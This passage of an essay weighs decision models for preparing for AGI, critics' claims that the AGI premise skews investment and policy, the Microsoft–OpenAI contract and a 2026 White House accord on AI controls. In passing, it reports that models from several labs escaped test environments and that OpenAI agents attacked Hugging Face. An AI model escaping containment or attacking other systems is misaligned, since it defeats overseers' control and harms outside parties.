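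The victim of the mugging could also imagine a second stranger who punishes everyone who pays the first. There is no more evidence for one than for the other, so neither threat gives a reason to act. This reply works against the mugger but not against preparation for AGI, because researchers can explain why unmonitored agents are more dangerous than monitored ones and can point to incidents. The reply also works against someone who supports a drastic measure by citing the size of *L* alone, because a worldwide system for controlling AI might also have some small chance of ending in a permanent tyranny, which would be a vast loss too.

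*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different decision rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching at least one. The rule doesn't force anyone to give up a modest guaranteed sum for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous prize, because the sum gives a far better chance of getting something. Taken alone, it also doesn't recommend many sensible precautions, because skipping them leaves people slightly better off if nothing goes wrong. The paper argues that under plausible conditions the rule still captures most ordinary reasoning about expected value.

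Even with these replies, an argument that relies only on nobody having disproved AGI fails, as Nordmann said. A planner needs positive reasons to think that *p* is above the threshold. The 2026 measurements provide them for the cheap programme, but it is reasonable to disagree about the expensive one.

### Building or refusing

So far the model has treated AGI as something that happens to people, like an earthquake. But people build it, and they could decide not to. That choice also depends on the benefit *B* that AGI would bring if it arrived. Suppose for the moment that a refusal to build is completely effective and costs nothing to enforce, so that refusing is worth zero. Here *p* is the chance that the builders succeed. Building with preparation beats refusing only if

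*p*(*B* − (1 − *r*)*L*) > *C*

With the same numbers as before, AGI causes a loss of 800 even if people prepare. The table gives the expected value of building AGI when preparation costs 2. The value of refusing to build it is zero.

| Chance of success | *B* = 700, unprepared | *B* = 700, prepared | *B* = 900, unprepared | *B* = 900, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 10% | −30 | −12 | −10 | +8 |
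| 50% | −150 | −52 | −50 | +48 |

If the benefit is 700, refusing is better than building at every probability, and the more likely AGI is, the more people lose by building it. If the benefit is 900, building with preparation is better than refusing once *p* is above 2%. In both cases, building with preparation is better than building without it whenever *p* is above 1%.

The probability mainly affects whether to plan for AGI at all, while the choice between building and refusing depends much more on *B*, *L* and *r*. This explains how DeepMind and MIRI can make similar forecasts and reach opposite conclusions. Their largest disagreement is about *r*, the share of the loss that careful work would avert, so a better forecast of when AGI will arrive would not bring them much closer to agreement. With a benefit of 700 and an even chance of success, building would beat refusing if preparation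 averted a little over 30% of the loss instead of 20%.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues disagree with the builders mainly about *B*. If companies have privately chosen what counts as success, outsiders have little reason to accept the companies' estimate of its value.

### Rivals, unknown odds and unequal losses

No real refusal is completely effective. Suppose refusal fails half the time because a rival builds AGI without preparing. With a benefit of 700, refusing is then worth −150*p* instead of zero. Building with preparation is worth −100*p* − 2, which is better whenever *p* is above 4%. This puts numbers on the argument that others will build AGI anyway. It assumes that the careful developer's AGI replaces the rival's. If the rival builds one too, building looks worse.

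People who refuse to build can also prepare in case somebody else does. That combination is worth −50*p* − 2, which is better than building at every probability. A developer would reply that nobody can prepare well without working on frontier models. The two options would be equal if preparation by people who do not build were half as effective, averting 10% of the loss instead of 20%. Anthropic and its critics could usefully argue about whether such preparation is that much less effective, since much of the case for safety-minded companies depends on it. The model also omits the cost of enforcing a refusal, which could be large if governments had to inspect the world's chips.

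Nobody knows the value of *p* either. Price points out that people managing risk often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. A range is often enough. If every serious estimate lies between 5% and 80%, the cheap programme is justified and only the expensive one needs further argument. But *r* and *L* are at least as uncertain as *p*, and someone who has already made up their mind can choose values that support their conclusion. The model is much more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding what they should do.

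It also adds up everyone's gains and losses without accounting for who receives them. Suppose that, in the case where the benefit is 700 and building is a bad choice for humanity as a whole, the builders receive 70 of the benefit, suffer 8 of the remaining loss of 800 and pay the whole cost of preparation. They gain on average whenever *p* is above about 3%, even though humanity as a whole loses. They might be honest about the risks and still decide to build. The people who would suffer most of the loss have a claim to take part in the decision, even if the estimate of *p* is correct.

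Collingridge also wanted to involve people who are usually left out of decisions about technology. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence over more powerful groups. This is especially difficult with AGI, which could affect everybody.

### Duties that do not depend on the odds

Some people reject this kind of calculation altogether. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was disturbed when some users believed that ELIZA, a simple chatbot he wrote in the 1960s, was intelligent. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his 1976 conclusion that the limits on the use of computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts". Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right, but he thought people should not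 give them such tasks.

Weizenbaum's argument did not depend on doubting what machines could do. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to a critical review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He also thought it wrong to call something impossible because nobody yet knew how to do it. McCarthy saw no objection to computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that surgeons had "cured" some mental disorders by cutting into the brain, and asked what harm that had done. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

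If he is right, a working machine therapist would be no more acceptable than a failed one, and people can conclude this before anyone knows whether such a machine is possible. Similarly, a society that does not want machines to sentence criminals can pass a law against it now.

Still, Weizenbaum did not completely separate "ought" from "can". He wrote that since nobody has a way to make computers wise, people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. A wise computer would remove that objection, but it might not remove his objection that a machine's intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns because the machine does not grow up among people. Researchers could also study whether patients do come to see themselves as objects.

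Jonas's rule is also a duty of this kind, since it forbids gambling with humanity's existence for the sake of a better life, however large *B* is. But almost any new technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so anyone who applies the rule has to decide which risks are too small to count. Price suggests a very rough standard from commercial aviation, where he estimates about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. By that standard, nobody could justify building AGI for the sake of prosperity unless they were more than 99.99999% sure that it would not destroy humanity. A government that adopted both the rule and the standard could forbid AGI without first settling whether it was feasible, because no argument for impossibility is anywhere near that certain. It would also have to forbid any other research whose worst outcome it could not rule out with the same confidence, which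 is a good reason to think the standard is too strict.

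## Whether assuming AGI changes what gets built and regulated

In the decision model, planners can estimate *p*, the chance that AGI arrives, but can't affect it. Several critics think that planning for AGI does affect that chance, as well as which harms get attention and who makes the rules.

In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people are not set up to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so. Once somebody accepts that AGI would bring a benefit that large, hardly any present harm can outweigh it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented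 are "a form of murder". Nordmann had warned in 2007 that talk of a cure for ageing would lead to that accusation.

Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them now. A company that promises insulin has to produce something that works as insulin. AGI has no agreed definition or date, so its promoters can say it is close enough to need money now but too far off for anyone to call it late. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He notes that since the middle of the last century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades.

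Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, published *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* in the same month. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which introduced an earlier version, he argues that the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws resources away from the risks of particular applications, and he fears it will lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy. AI Now thinks the same belief gives governments an excuse to do too little. Both could be right about different governments, in which case the belief does not determine policy by itself.

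These critics make three claims that need separate evidence. They say the premise attracts investment that hastens AGI, diverts attention from present harms, and gives its promoters authority over policy.

### Investment

Companies use the prospect of AGI to raise money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up, and Belsunces Gonçalves reports that its explicit purpose was AGI research. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with the promise that AGI is "coming very, very soon", beside a photograph of Donald Trump and three executives announcing an investment in AI infrastructure.

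But investors may have had other reasons to pay. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* proposes a simpler explanation for the boom, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the investment then made people worry about existential risk. Belsunces Gonçalves cannot rule this out, because he analyses what AGI's promoters say, not how investors decide. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing companies with similar products and sales, only some of which promise AGI.

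The premise probably did matter earlier, before there was a ChatGPT to invest in. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in 2015, they wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, or damage it if people built or used it incorrectly. They took AGI seriously enough to start the laboratory that built ChatGPT, so belief in AGI helps explain why ChatGPT exists, even if the later investment was a response to ChatGPT itself. This fits Gebru's view that the goal of AGI influenced what companies built.

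Some of these critics can less easily argue that the money hastens AGI, because money can only hasten something possible. AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent $1 billion, partly because it feared Japanese dominance in AI. The programme failed to meet even its own goals. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction, so he can consistently complain that the premise leads to data centres being built around the world, but not that it brings AGI closer. Those who think AGI is achievable, including MIRI, have the most reason to fear that effect.

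They also have a reason to distrust predictions that AGI is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces such predictions to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 gave three causes of a coming transformation: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and the desire for competitive advantage. The third depends on what people believe. A company that expects its rivals to build AGI will hurry to build it first, and each company that does so makes the prediction seem more credible.

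### Attention to present harms

The claim about attention has the best direct test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

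Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

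The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the May study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger June study found no such drop. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

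This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about biased software, but it is weaker evidence about years of news coverage and hardly applies to institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee has a limited number of hearing days and a research funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

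O'Sullivan thinks regulatory priorities have already shifted. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose strongest duties applied to the most capable models, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks. But he concedes that the order also covered civil rights, competition and labour, and that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. These examples show that governments added future risks to their agendas, but not that they dropped anything as a result.

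His evidence on money has the same gap. He writes that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good by rational calculation, put significant sums into AI safety research, and that this funding drew young researchers to the field. He gives no figures for research on present harms, so readers can't tell from his essay whether that research shrank, stood still or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

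*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on global AI governance, reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In the United States, a Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and another on election deepfakes, both of which concern harms people already face.

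### Authority over policy

Those six hearings provide better evidence for the third claim. Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She counts ten witnesses from the technology industry but gives the total number of witnesses as both 16 and 21, so the industry supplied either a clear majority of them or just under half.

Leach found that senators repeated the industry's claim that nobody could stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He knew that experts had called for a pause, including two of his witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right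 about the politics, but saying so as chairman of an oversight committee also made a pause less likely.

If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, the only remaining choice is who builds it, and a company that presents itself as careful becomes hard to refuse. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this reasoning in an essay by Sam Altman, which describes AI as the result of thousands of years of accumulated discovery and leaves out the recent investment decisions that produced it, including Altman's own. Anyone who objects then seems to be resisting history, when they may only want a company to make a different decision.

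AI Now adds that assuming AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know things that programmers may not, yet they have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. If people expect AGI to overhaul all work, they will ask engineers what the change will look like and treat nurses only as people it affects.

All this is a strong case against assuming that AGI is *inevitable*. Shah and colleagues make the much weaker assumption that AGI is plausible by 2030. People who think AGI is near but avoidable often want to take authority away from the companies. Bengio and Russell, for example, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that superintelligence is not inevitable and blames the belief that it is for much of the bad argument about AI.

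### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, the assumption that AGI would arrive was part of one of the industry's most important contracts. TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) explains that, under the original terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, which may be why the companies reportedly defined AGI by a profit figure that accountants could check.

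OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company, and the two renegotiated their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft kept its rights until 2032, including rights to any models OpenAI built after reaching AGI. Under the new terms, an independent panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

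Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned both. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the February statement with the one of 27 April, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) said the change made the arrangement more predictable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break the old contract.

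The Brazilian magazine Exame wrote in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) that AGI had lost its contractual role and kept almost only a narrative one. Five months later, Greg Brockman could announce the "AGI era" without any loss to Microsoft. Under the original clause, Microsoft's lawyers would have had good reason to object.

The clause partly supports the critics, because control of products that people were already using depended partly on an undefined future technology. But the two companies removed the clause when assuming AGI made their business harder to plan, which counts against the idea that AI companies always gain by keeping the focus on AGI.

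### The White House accord

The US government has written the assumption of AGI into its official terminology. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on the same day he ordered a new version of the website America.gov that uses an AI chatbot to help people find public services. Officials are therefore supposed to call even that chatbot super intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the first order allowed 60 days to propose a federal definition, so agencies had to use the term before the government had defined it.

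Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats, and keep them from getting into other systems
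- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and will aim to have the board committees review compliance.

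Little in the accord depends on superintelligence, despite its title. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported models that got out of their test environments, so the promise to keep models out of other systems addresses something that had already happened. That counts against the criticism that people who talk about superintelligence ignore the present. But the accord does not mention biased decisions, surveillance at work or lost jobs, the harms that AI Now and O'Sullivan say the premise crowds out.

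The accord fits the claim about authority better. Each company works with an auditor, but there is no common testing method, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But he had already resisted new safety rules, so he might have preferred the same arrangement even if nobody had called the technology super intelligence.

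### What doubt can excuse

Doubting AGI can also affect regulation. Mueller argues that AGI is a myth and warns against overregulation on that basis, and a company that wanted no rules at all could use his argument. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that corporations once manufactured uncertainty about tobacco and climate change to delay regulation. AI companies, by contrast, mostly profit from belief in AGI, but one whose product has just caused harm may find it convenient to call warnings about AI science fiction.

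Doubt about AGI can also leave people unprepared. O'Sullivan wrote that time spent on aligning AGI that does not exist takes time away from addressing harms that affect millions of people. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Misalignment was by then causing harm, though no one had settled whether the agents were AGI. O'Sullivan acknowledges that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control that later informed more practical policy.

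He is less convincing when he writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe AGI is coming, rather than whether it is. Patients need to know whether a vaccine works, no matter who profits from it. The companies' interest also cannot explain why MIRI, which has no AI to sell, expects superintelligence and wants governments to ban it.

Whether the premise distorts anything therefore depends partly on whether it is true. If AGI is decades away or impossible, the money and hearing days spent on it are mostly a loss to other causes, but if it could arrive by 2030, some of that attention is reasonable. AI Now relies on the first possibility, citing the 2025 survey in which most researchers doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, but that survey is now weak evidence for it.

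### When planning raises the odds

We can add the claim about investment to the decision model from the last section. For the cheap programme, *L* is again 1,000, *r* is 0.2 and *C* is 2. If *p* is 10% and we leave aside the benefits of AGI, preparing gains 18.

Now suppose that planning for AGI also makes it more likely, by an amount *Δ*. The planners might found a laboratory, for example, or convince investors that AGI is near. The gain becomes

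*p* · *r* · *L* − *C* − *Δ* · (1 − *r*) · *L*

The last term is the loss that remains in the additional cases where AGI arrives. If planning raises *p* by two percentage points, to 12%, the gain falls from 18 to 2. It reaches zero at 2.25 points and becomes a loss of 6 at three points. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrative, but a programme that looks clearly worthwhile can do net harm through a fairly small side effect.

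However large *L* becomes, the break-even point never rises above *pr*/(1 − *r*), which is 2.5 points, because a larger *L* also makes each additional case of AGI worse. In the basic model, by contrast, a large enough *L* could justify almost any preparation. Better safeguards raise the break-even point much more. If preparation averted half the loss instead of a fifth, planning could raise *p* by 9.6 points before it did net harm. The break-even point is also higher if AGI is likely anyway. With *p* at 50% and the original safeguards, it is 12.25 points.

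Planning can also lower *p*. MIRI's work assumes AGI but aims to prevent it, and in this example each percentage point it took off *p* would add 8 to the gain. Critics who object to all planning for AGI because it hastens AGI overlook the people who plan in order to stop it.

The size of *Δ* depends on what the planners do. A small group that tests other people's models for dangerous abilities is unlikely to raise the world's chance of AGI by two points. The founders of a leading laboratory might, so AI Now's complaint that people who fear AGI have sped up the industry applies much more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to METR. Similarly, a government that pays for monitoring adds little to *Δ*, but one that subsidises data centres so that its own companies reach AGI first could add a lot.
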